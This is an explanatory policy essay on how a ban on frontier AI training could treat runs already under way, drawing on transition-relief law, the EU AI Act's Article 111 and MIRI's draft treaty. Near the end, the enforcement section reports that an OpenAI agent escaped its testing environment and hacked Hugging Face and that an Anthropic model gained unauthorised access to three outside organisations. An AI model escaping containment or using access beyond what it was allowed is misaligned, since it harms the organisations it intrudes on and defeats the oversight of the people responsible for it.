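# How a ban on unlicensed frontier AI training could treat runs already under way

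## What a transition rule for a training ban has to decide

A frontier licensing ban forbids anyone to train an AI model above a set scale or capability without a licence. The authority in charge might license several developers or only one. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Most proposals measure scale in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a training run. As of December 2026, no such ban is in force anywhere. Existing laws such as the EU AI Act attach duties to large models but let developers train them.

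On the day a ban took effect, some models would be in public use, others would be finished but unreleased, and others would be weeks or months from completion. The transition rule is the part of the law that sets out what happens to them.

### Why some proposals reserve training for one project

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaty proposals published since 2023. Some set a single threshold and regulate whatever exceeds it. Others add a higher one above which only a joint international laboratory may train, and a few add a third above which nobody may. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* is a recent example of the joint approach. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The project's founding members would be the United States, four close intelligence allies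 and the main countries in the chip supply chain except Taiwan. They would invest in the project and agree to ban all frontier training runs outside it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) combines government pre-approval of large runs with a US-led allied partnership that could carry out the frontier runs itself.

The main attraction of a monopoly is that it gives the developer time. A developer with rivals close behind can hardly stop for three months to study a worrying result. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that a project without such rivals could slow down at the most dangerous point, and could also hold back military uses while pushing ahead with others. Exemptions therefore do more harm than they would under an ordinary licensing scheme, because a single exempted run that finishes at the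 frontier gives the joint project a rival and takes away its freedom to slow down.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes a narrower monopoly, covering only training that exceeds a compute threshold and has a particular aim. Its main concern is AI that can automate AI research. A transition rule based on that definition would have to provide a way to determine both the size and the purpose of an unfinished run.

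### What exists on the day

The first large run, usually called pre-training, takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. The model predicts pieces of text or other data, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. The developer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current parameters, mainly so that a hardware fault does not destroy the work. A checkpoint also lets the developer stop and resume a year later or in another country. Each checkpoint is itself a model, and one saved late in the run works, though less well than the finished version would.

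In post-training, the next stage, the developer fine-tunes the model on chosen examples and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. This stage has no natural end, since the developer can train a model further long after its release. Staff commonly use a new model inside the company before the public sees it. The developer then releases the model, either as an online service or as a download of its parameters, which the developer cannot take back.

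A ban therefore meets four kinds of model, and a rule that prohibits only training affects each of them differently.

| Model on the cutoff date | What the developer holds | What a ban on training alone would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Released | Finished parameters, perhaps with copies in other hands | Further post-training, but not use |
| Trained but unreleased | Finished parameters, often in internal use | Further post-training, but not internal use or release |
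| Part-trained | Checkpoints, and chips booked for the remaining weeks | The rest of the run, but not use of the latest checkpoint |
| Planned | Chips, data, staff, contracts, perhaps small test runs | The whole run |

The boundaries between the rows are hard to draw. A model could count as "trained" when pre-training ends, or only when post-training does. Scholefield and colleagues note a related disagreement over whether compute thresholds should count pre-training alone or also the computation spent on later enhancement and on running the model. If only pre-training counts, a developer who finished it the day before the cutoff can keep improving the model for years, but if everything counts, the next routine update to a released model may need a licence.

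The line between planned and part-trained models is just as hard to draw, because a developer can start a run with very little compute and scale it up later. The dates when training began and ended are also harder to verify than a release date, because they are recorded in the developer's own logs rather than made public.

### Which date counts

The cutoff date decides whether a training run counts as old or new. It can be the date when governments announce the rule, when a legislature enacts it (or, for a treaty, when states sign and ratify it), when it enters into force and becomes binding, or when penalties begin, which may be later still. It can also be earlier than all of these.

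*On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell 2008) quotes two American zoning provisions that protect existing buildings from new rules but differ in their cutoff date and in whether they mention unfinished work. A Massachusetts statute covers structures and uses "lawfully in existence or lawfully begun" before the first published notice of the public hearing. An ordinance of Bloomington, Indiana, covers those that lawfully existed on the effective date. Applied to AI, the Massachusetts wording would protect a run that started before the government gave notice of the ban, even if it had months to go. The Bloomington wording would protect a run that started after the notice, provided that it finished by the date the ban took effect.

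If penalties start later than the ban itself, a developer who trains in between breaks the law but faces no penalty, unless the penalties apply retroactively. Enforcement through hardware would close this gap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes chips with tamper-proof limits on computation and chips that need a licence to operate. Under such a system, an unlicensed run would stop when the controls took effect, whatever the penalty schedule, and an exempt run would need working authorisation for its chips before then.

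A rule with a late effective date can still harm people who made decisions before it. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, gives the example of an investment that pays off evenly over thirty years. If the tax on it changes after the first year and the change applies only to the future, the investor still faces the new tax on twenty-nine years of returns. A training ban is an extreme case. A run yields no return until it produces a usable model, so even a ban that applies only to the future can take away the whole return on a run already under way.

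### Exemption and extra time

Grandfathering lets something that existed or had begun before the cutoff continue under the old rules. This exemption can be permanent or lapse after a sunset period. Delayed compliance gives people extra time before the new duty applies to them in full.

In most regulation, an exemption is easy to tell apart from a delay. Suppose a law requires developers to publish a safety plan. An exempt developer never has to write one, while a developer given a twelve-month delay uses the time to write the plan, then publishes it and continues its business. The delay serves the law's purpose because the developer needs the time to comply.

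A grace period before a ban gives developers extra time to train, not time they need to prepare, because they comply by stopping the run, which they can do in an afternoon. If the grace period lasts six months, a run with five months left is fully exempt. A developer whose run has eight months left gets six months of training and a checkpoint, plus a strong reason to add chips and finish early. The delay serves its usual purpose, giving developers time to apply and be assessed, only where the authority may really grant a licence. If one joint project holds the only licence, other developers have nothing to apply for.

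Kaplow reached a similar ranking for bans on hazardous products. For a given amount of relief, he put compensation first, grandfathering second and delay last. Compensation pays the producer, but production ends on the day of the ban. Grandfathering lets existing producers continue. Delay lets them continue for a while and also lets new producers enter. He also preferred applying a rule partially at once to applying it fully later, arguing that the last few per cent of a reform usually bring the least benefit. That reasoning applies poorly to a training run, where the last few per cent of the computation may turn a checkpoint into the model the ban was meant to prevent.

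### Kaplow's case against relief

In law, transition relief means any softening of a new rule for people who acted under the old one. Its traditional defence is that people relied on the law as it stood. Kaplow finds this circular, because people can expect relief only where governments usually grant it, so their expectations do not settle what the practice should be.

Louis Kaplow made his positive argument in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), which held that uncertainty about government action is in many respects like any other uncertainty, and that markets seem to handle it more efficiently than government relief does. According to Adler's *Legal Transitions*, the article overturned the conventional wisdom of its day. The 2003 restatement uses floods to explain the mechanism. People who will bear their own losses build less on a flood plain. If the government promises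 to cover half the damage, they ignore that half and build too much. Likewise, the likelier a product is to prove dangerous and be outlawed, the less a firm should invest in it, and a promise of relief weakens that caution. Where the product was harmful all along, Kaplow would sometimes also make the new rule retroactive, so that firms take account of harm done before the regulator noticed.

The argument depends on several conditions he sets out. The reform must be a good one, since relief that blunts a mistaken reform does good. Investors must know the relief policy in advance and believe that the government will keep to it. The relief policy must not change which reforms the government adopts. Investors must also be able to spread the risk, through insurance or wide ownership. He has complained that readers of the 1986 article overlooked its qualifications, though he also puts some of the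 blame on his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness".

For a training ban, the second condition is the weakest. No government has a record of handling part-trained models, so developers have to guess, and Kaplow leaves open what to do when a major reform is likely but its transition terms are unknown. Insurance is doubtful too. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, argues that insurance against legal change is largely unavailable because the losses are correlated, and a ban that halted every frontier run on the same day would make them very highly correlated. Shavell concludes that legal change should generally be milder where people cannot insure against it. Kaplow's alternative to insurance, wide ownership, is more plausible here because large listed companies own or finance much of frontier AI development.

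In the standard product ban, the harm comes from continued production, and a firm that fears the ban produces less. A finished model, however, keeps its value after training stops. If the ban spares finished models and halts unfinished ones, a developer who expects it could sensibly either start fewer runs, as Kaplow would want, or finish the current one sooner. Refusing relief to unfinished runs therefore gives the right incentive only if the rule also limits what developers may do with models completed shortly before the cutoff.

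### Shavell's case for exempting past conduct

Steven Shavell starts from a factory that installed an approved smoke scrubber five years ago. A better and cheaper one is now on sale. A new factory should obviously install it, but the old factory would pay the full price of the new device for only a small further cut in pollution. Shavell's rule is to leave the old precaution in place as long as

p(x₁)h ≤ x\* + p(x\*)h

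where h is the harm if an accident happens, x₁ is what the factory spent on the old precaution, x\* is the cost of the best new one, and p is the chance of an accident with each. In his example the old device leaves a 7 per cent risk and a $20,000 replacement would leave 5 per cent. With harm at $700,000, keeping the old device costs society $49,000 and replacing it costs $55,000, so the factory should keep it. With harm at $900,000 and a $22,000 device that cuts the risk to 4 per cent, the figures are $63,000 and $58,000, and the exemption should go.

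The result depends on the old precaution being durable and still doing some good, but a half-finished training run is not a precaution. Shavell also considers activities that no earlier standard governed, where a new rule brings the whole gain from a standard instead of an improvement on an earlier one. He finds that an exemption for these activities makes sense only if adapting an existing operation costs much more than building a new one correctly. Stopping a run involves little adaptation, and the developer's loss is the model it would have had.

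His comparison can still be adapted. Let V be the value of the finished model to society apart from its dangers, C the full cost of training it, S the part of that cost already spent, and H the expected harm. Forbidding new runs makes sense if H is greater than V − C. Finishing an existing run costs only C − S, so stopping it makes sense if H is greater than V − C + S. An exemption for existing runs is efficient when H falls between those two values, which differ by S. If the checkpoint from a stopped run is still useful, for instance to the joint project, its value narrows that range.

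How much this helps a developer depends on the harm expected from the model. Sunk spending could justify an exemption for someone who expects frontier models to cause only limited fraud and cyberattacks. But anyone who thinks that one such model might escape human control will put H far above the band, and no plausible amount of training spending would then justify letting the run continue. The case for exemption also strengthens as S grows, so it is strongest for the run closest to completion, which will cause harm soonest. Shavell's incremental reasoning fits best where equally capable models are already in wide use, because stopping one more prevents little extra harm.

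Shavell replies to Kaplow that where the law sets standards, firms are not free to choose their present conduct, so the hope of an exemption cannot distort it. A factory, for example, must install whatever scrubber the regulator prescribes. Before a frontier ban, though, developers choose how large a run to start and when, so Kaplow's worry about incentives applies in full. Shavell concedes a similar point. When he assumes firms can decide whether and when to enter an activity, some enter early to secure the exemption, and he concludes that exemptions are then less often desirable.

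He also doubts exemptions with no time limit when the exempted thing becomes more harmful or costs more to maintain as it ages. A sunset period can end the lawful use of an old model, but it cannot recall parameters that others have copied. If a training run becomes dangerous once it is complete, a time limit is useful only if it expires before then.

A legislature could set these terms itself by writing the cutoff into the statute, or it could let the licensing authority decide run by run. That would allow for differences between runs, but Kaplow warns that case-by-case relief invites costly lobbying. Masur and Nash's *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief* (2010) points out that scholars have mostly asked when relief is justified and largely neglected which institution is best placed to decide.

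### The deadline rush

In a deadline rush, people bring activity forward, or make it look further along than it is, so that it falls on the favourable side of a cutoff date. Kaplow noted that when a rule takes effect after a delay, new investors may hurry in beforehand, especially if whatever they complete by then will be exempt. A developer facing a training ban could rent more chips to finish sooner, cut safety testing to save weeks, or start a nominal run so that it could later claim the real one had begun. The size of the rush depends on how much notice developers have and how easily they can meet the cutoff's test. Developers have reason to start early if the rule protects runs "begun" by a future date, and to finish quickly if it protects only completed models. Setting the cutoff on or before the day of the announcement removes most of the time to react, although developers who expect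 a ban may hurry before any government announces one.

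## The EU AI Act's extra time for models already on the market

Article 111(3) of the EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models "placed on the market before 2 August 2025" until 2 August 2027 to comply. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Providers of later models had to comply immediately. The rule is a case of delayed compliance, since the duties eventually apply to the older models too. The cutoff date matters less than it would under a ban, but the drafters still had to decide which models counted as old.

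The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act's rules on these models, which it enforces. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

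### Release as the test of age

A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's examples include a download, a cloud service, a chatbot and an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call the model. Supply outside the EU doesn't count, so a model that Americans had used for a year would still have counted as new if it first reached the EU on 3 August 2025.

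Article 111(3) distinguishes only between released and unreleased models, so it treats all unreleased models alike, whether finished, part-trained or planned. A provider with one day of training left on 2 August 2025 got no more time than a provider that had not yet started. Using release as the test makes it fairly easy to check. It also means that a developer who wants the extra time for a model has to release it, not just finish training it.

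The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. This stops a company from avoiding the duties by keeping a commercially important model in-house. But a provider could also cite the example to claim an earlier market date. A company that had run its customer support on an unreleased model since June 2025 could argue that the model was already on the market by August, and the evidence would be in the company's own records. The Commission leaves such questions to case-by-case assessment.

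If a developer supplies a model only outside the EU, but another company builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission treats the model as reaching the EU market with the product. The developer is then the provider, unless it had clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU. In that case, the duties fall on the company that sold the product.

### What the Commission told providers in July 2025

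The European Commission issued the guidelines on 18 July 2025, fifteen days before the cutoff. Under Section 5.3, which covers the transition, providers need not retrain old models, or make them "unlearn" material by removing its influence on the parameters, if this is impossible for actions already taken, if some information about the training data is unavailable, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify each such case in its copyright policy and its summary of training content. This exemption is permanent, so it still applies after August 2027.

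The Act gave providers no extra time for models that were unfinished at the cutoff. However, the Commission asked providers that expected difficulty in complying to tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, how and when they would comply. The request covered any provider that had trained, was training or was planning to train a model for release after the cutoff. The AI Office promised "particular consideration" to providers that had never released a systemic-risk model in the EU, in particular to help them release on time. Grandfathering usually favours established firms, because they own what already exists. Here the informal leniency favoured newcomers, who had no earlier systemic-risk models in the EU that could benefit from Article 111(3).

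Providers that had trained, were training or were planning to train a systemic-risk model for later release in the EU had to notify the Commission within two weeks of 2 August 2025. For later runs, the Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run starts, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. The notification should include the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used to calculate it.

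Such a register would help a government planning a ban, since it would show who was preparing a large run before anyone had a reason to exaggerate their progress. The EU version would only partly meet this need, because it leaves out runs that the developer does not intend for the EU market, and a compute estimate for the whole run does not show how much of it is complete. A register for a ban would also need dated checkpoints or readings from the chips.

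The Commission insisted that the duties applied from 2025, but it could take no enforcement action until 2 August 2026. From that date, it said, it would enforce with fines against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". The phrase suggests that a provider who had corrected its earlier failures by then would escape a fine for them. Guidelines cannot shorten the period that Article 111(3) grants older models until 2027, although the phrase, read alone, could seem to cover those models too. The Commission also planned to take into account that outside model evaluation is immature and that different evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods.

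### How far a provider can keep training an old model

According to the European Commission, the extra time covers old models "throughout their entire lifecycle", not only as they stood on 2 August 2025. Under section 2.2 of the guidelines, that lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, and any development the provider does downstream of that run, before or after release, is part of the same model. The Commission chose this broad definition because it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Developers constantly derive models from one another, for instance by merging the parameters of several models or by training one model to imitate another, which is called distillation.

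The broad definition is useful for new models because it makes providers assess risks continuously, from pre-training through every update, and keeps them from treating each update as a separate product. For models already on the market, the same breadth favours the provider. The guidelines set no limit on how much compute a provider can add to its own model, or on what capabilities the model can gain, before the provider loses the extra time.

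Suppose a provider spent 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a model and released it in July 2025. Over the following year it spends another 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning, and the model becomes much more capable. On the Commission's reading, this is still the old model, so the provider has until August 2027 to comply fully. A competitor that released a weaker model in September 2025 had duties from the day of release. The Commission's reading also seems to give providers until August 2027 to meet the systemic-risk duties for an old model that began below 10²⁵ FLOP and passed that threshold through later training.

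A part-trained model could benefit in the same way. The Commission treats all stages of a model's development, including the pre-training run, as the same model. A provider halfway through a run in July 2025 could therefore have released a working checkpoint in the EU, finished the run in the autumn and argued that the final model had been on the market since July. The Commission might have rejected that argument, and a court might have agreed with the Commission, but the wording of the guidelines supports the provider. Under a training ban with the same definitions, a premature release could protect months of further training.

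The extra time has some limit, because a new large pre-training run from random starting parameters begins a new lifecycle, even if the provider sells the result under the old name. A run that starts from the old model's parameters is harder to classify. The Commission's annex on counting compute covers models initialised from existing parameters and adds the earlier compute to their total. That suggests a provider can build a new model on an old one, but the lifecycle definition treats the provider's later work as a continuation of the old model. A provider who wanted the extra time would describe such a run as further development.

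If the definition had been tightened so that any update ended the extra time, a provider might have left security flaws and harmful behaviour in an old model uncorrected until 2027. The Commission could have avoided this by allowing small updates and capping large ones, as some draft treaties do. It already had a suitable cap, but applies it only to companies other than the model's provider.

### The one-third test for outside modifiers

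The European Commission regards a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the model in the example above, the limit would be 10²⁵ FLOP. The original provider could double the training compute and keep the extra time, while an outside company that added 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would become a provider itself.

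The outside company would apparently have duties at once, because its modified model would first reach the market after 2 August 2025. This follows from the definitions, since the guidelines have no express rule about modifications of old models. The documentation, copyright and training-summary duties would cover only the modification. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

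The Commission made the test relative because further training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed number of FLOP would catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. If an outsider does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model, or a third of 10²³ for any other. In the example, this would lower the outsider's limit from 10²⁵ to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would exceed the limit and described the test as mainly forward-looking.

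Its reason for treating outsiders differently is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification by someone else will change the risks. That reason makes sense for deciding who should assess the modified model, but it does not justify giving the provider unlimited extra time for its own modifications, which can change the model just as much.

A legislature could apply the one-third test to everyone, but two problems would remain. The first is deciding who modified the model. The lifecycle includes development "on behalf of the provider", and when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's API, the Commission considers control of the parameters an important factor in deciding which of them modified it. An outside company near the limit could therefore try to have the original provider run the training. The second problem is distillation. The Commission's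 counting rules do not require providers to include the compute that trained the parent model, so a developer could train an old model to imitate a far stronger one and gain much of its ability while keeping the counted compute below a third. A limit meant to hold an old model at its existing level would need to restrict capability gains as well as compute.

### High-risk systems and the 2026 amendments

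The Act lets older general-purpose models change freely for a limited time before they must comply, but it treats high-risk AI systems, which are those in sensitive uses or regulated products, differently. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system on the market before the requirements for such systems apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. This exemption has no general end date, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

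The exemption also covers units sold after the deadline. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, if at least one unit of a given type and model was lawfully on the market or in service before the deadline, the provider may go on selling further units of the same design. This gives a developer good reason to get one unit out before the deadline.

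The amendments replaced Article 111(2)'s fixed cutoff of 2 August 2026 with the date on which the high-risk requirements apply, as the old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows. That date is 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for those connected with the regulated products in Annex I. Parliament and the Council attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The change extends the exemption to another sixteen months of new Annex III systems and another two years of new Annex I systems.

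The amending regulation that postponed the requirements entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they would have applied. A slower competitor could therefore still obtain any exemption that a company would have gained by rushing a system out by the original date. Companies may reasonably expect another postponement next time. That expectation weakens Kaplow's argument about transition relief, which assumes that people know the government's policy and believe the government will keep to it.

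The changes did not affect Article 111(3). The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, keeps the same two dates for general-purpose models. A new Article 111(4) gives providers of generative systems already on the market four more months to meet the duty to mark AI-generated content.

| Rule in the consolidated text | What counts as old | Relief for old models or systems | Effect of later changes |
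|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, Article 111(3) | On the EU market before 2 August 2025 | Until 2 August 2027 | Further training by the provider does not end it, on the Commission's reading |
| High-risk systems, Article 111(2) | On the market or in service before 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No general end date; 2 August 2030 for public-authority systems | A significant design change ends it |
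| Marking of AI-generated content, Article 111(4) | On the market before 2 August 2026 | Until 2 December 2026 | No separate rule |
| Prohibited practices, Article 5 | No separate class | None | Not applicable |

The last row shows the closest thing in the Act to a ban. Article 5 prohibits certain practices outright, and the exemption for old high-risk systems leaves those prohibitions in force. The 2026 amendments added two more, against AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. These took effect on 2 December 2026, about four months after the amending regulation entered into force. EU legislators judged these practices unacceptable and gave existing systems no more time than new ones. But they did not prohibit development. The European Parliament and Council wrote that the new prohibitions should not stop providers from developing the technical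 capability to generate images and similar material. A frontier training ban would have to go further and stop work before any product existed.

### Whether developers rushed to release before August 2025

The available evidence is not enough to tell whether developers rushed models onto the EU market to beat the 2025 cutoff. A cluster of releases in July 2025 would not prove it, because developers also time releases to match competitors or fit their own product plans. Proof would require internal schedules showing that a company moved a launch forward, or a pattern such as limited EU releases of unfinished models in the last days of July.

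Developers had enough notice of the duties for general-purpose models. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a year before those duties applied, which left time for a whole training run. But developers had no clear idea until late in that year how much a model would benefit from already being on the market. The European Commission consulted on the guidelines in April and May 2025 and published its interpretation of "entire lifecycle" only in July. By then it was too late to plan a new run with that interpretation in mind, though a company with a finished model or a usable checkpoint could still have released it before the duties applied.

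Releasing a model just before the deadline brought a modest benefit. A provider that released on 1 August 2025 instead of 3 August put off its duties by two years. The Commission could not impose fines for the first of those years anyway, so the earlier release added protection from fines only from August 2026 to August 2027, when newer models might already have replaced the one released. A provider planning another model soon would gain even less, because it would have to prepare for compliance anyway, and the Commission allows one copyright policy to cover all of a provider's models.

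We would learn little about a training ban even from good evidence that no provider rushed to release a model before the EU date. A developer that missed the cutoff for a ban could lose the whole model, whereas a provider that missed the EU date only had to complete its paperwork and risk assessments sooner.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the Commission can demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission had adopted detailed rules of procedure on 20 July, according to Sorainen's *European legal update* (2026).

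The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Supervision had been very cooperative until then, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. He takes the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects providers to have used the preceding period to prepare. He also reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions.

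In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented theft of a model, what access they gave to outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal requests about copyright. Companies that left those informal requests unanswered during the year faced no penalties, but a company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one and then a fine.

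In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, went further, saying that the Act "is fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

During the summer an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. These incidents became the first test of how far the Act reaches. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the Commission was investigating both companies and had sent them formal requests after finding the documents they volunteered insufficient. Lawyers objected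 that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside its scope. If they are right, the EU's market test has a further weakness as a template for a training ban, because the most dangerous behaviour may occur before a model reaches the market.

Staffing limits what the AI Office can check. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The transition rules add to the work because someone has to judge whether internal use put a model on the market before the cutoff, or whether a provider's second large run produced a new model.

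## Draft treaties that ban large training runs

The EU AI Act lets companies train models of any size. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) instead propose a halt to large training runs, led by the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that anyone who builds superhuman AI with present methods will most likely cause a catastrophe. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses, but its definitions and deadlines are precise enough to apply to a particular model.

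### Three limits on compute

Article IV would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³. Runs within those limits would need approval only if they exceed 10²² FLOP. The developer's government would have to report such a run before it starts and give an international technical body access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could ask for checkpoints or order a pause.

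These limits were low even for 2025. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk only if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost around a million dollars. MIRI chose a limit below the frontier because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model requires, and because better algorithms will get more out of each FLOP by the time an agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues kept the 10²⁴ and 10²² limits in the July 2026 conference version.

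### How the draft treats old models

The transition rule, a single sentence in the definitions, counts any training of "an AI created before this Agreement entered into force" as post-training, so the lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies. The old model may run indefinitely, but its developer can barely improve it. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the limit is a third of 1 per cent of the original compute. The EU guidelines would let the same developer double the compute and keep its extra time to comply.

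The rule also avoids two weaknesses of the EU approach. A developer cannot escape it by starting a "new" model from an old model's parameters, because the test is whether the training changes an existing AI. A developer also gains little by releasing an unfinished model before the deadline, since the rule allows only another 10²³ FLOP of training on that version.

Article IV limits each post-training run but has no rule for adding runs together. A developer could therefore propose several runs of just under 10²³ FLOP, or try many below 10²² FLOP, which need no approval. MIRI describes the allowance as post-training old models "up to" the limit, which sounds like a total for each model, so the omission may be an oversight.

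Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer could use an old frontier model to generate training data for a new, smaller one. The limits count only training operations, so generating the data does not count toward them, and training the new model may use up to 10²⁴ FLOP. The list of approved techniques covers data generation, so the technical body could restrict distillation, but only for runs above 10²² FLOP.

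### Whether a half-trained checkpoint is an existing AI

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no article on training runs in progress. If a developer is halfway through a run of 10²⁶ FLOP when the agreement enters into force, how much more training it may do depends on whether its latest checkpoint counts as an AI "created" before that day.

The draft's definition of AI suggests that a checkpoint from the middle of a frontier run counts as AI, because it covers any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, and such a checkpoint can do that. Article IV also requires governments to supply "checkpoints of the model" on request, "including the final trained model", which suggests that the finished model is just the last checkpoint. However, the draft defines pre-training as the run that initially optimises the parameters, and that run is still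 under way. The clause that sets the 10²³ limit gives "models trained before the agreement" as its example, which suggests finished models.

If the checkpoint is not an existing AI, the run falls under the 10²⁴ limit for new training. The draft does not settle whether compute used before the treaty takes effect counts towards that limit.

| Reading of the draft | Further training allowed | Share of the remaining 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
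|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint is an existing AI | 10²³ FLOP | 0.2 per cent |
| It is not, and earlier compute counts | None | 0 |
| It is not, and only later compute counts | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 per cent |

Under the last reading, an unfinished model would get ten times the allowance of a finished one, so a developer with a completed model would have reason to claim that pre-training was still under way. This reading is also the only one that would let a developer finish a run that was 99 per cent complete.

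The anomaly is worse for smaller runs. Inspectors could approve a run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP if it began after the treaty entered into force. A developer that had completed a quarter of the same run by then would have 6 × 10²³ FLOP left. If the checkpoint counts as an existing AI, the developer would have to stop, although it could apply to start the run again from random parameters. The draft also requires developers to report any run above 10²² FLOP and get approval before training starts, which is impossible for a run that has already started.

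The draft has no specific rule for unfinished runs. The closest provision is Article IV, which requires a government that discovers a run above the limits to report it to the technical body and halt it. The run may resume only with that body's approval, for which the draft gives no criteria. The United States and China can each veto the body's decisions, so an American company could resume its run only if China did not object. If the company carried on without authorisation, it would be presumed under the agreement to be trying to build superintelligence. Other states could then respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force.

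By default, then, large unfinished runs stop. Scher and colleagues suggest governments could pay owners who hand over chips, but they propose no payment for an interrupted run, even though Kaplow preferred compensation to other forms of relief. Negotiators could remove most of the ambiguity by giving each existing set of parameters, finished or not, one total allowance for all training after the cutoff. They could then exempt runs small enough to be lawful if started from scratch.

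### Before entry into force and the 120 days after it

Developers may indefinitely run any model they finish before the agreement takes effect, so those that expect the agreement have a strong reason to finish by then. MIRI imagined it taking effect one to two years after the proposal, which is enough time to plan and complete a frontier run. The small allowance for old models strengthens the incentive, because developers would also need to complete their reinforcement learning before the deadline. The draft has no earlier cutoff date, such as the day negotiations open, to weaken this incentive.

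The training limits apply as soon as the treaty enters into force, but governments then have 120 days to find their chips, register them and consolidate them in declared facilities. This duty covers every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Inspectors may have no access to a cluster until a government declares it.

A developer willing to break the rules could perform about 10²⁷ FLOP on a cluster of 100,000 H100s before the 120 days ran out. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in about a tenth of a day, so it would complete the second half of the 10²⁶ run in six days. They also expect intelligence agencies to know already where such large sites are. But an agency that knows where a data centre is may still not know whether its chips are training a new model or serving users of an old one, and readings of power and heat from outside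 give only some clues.

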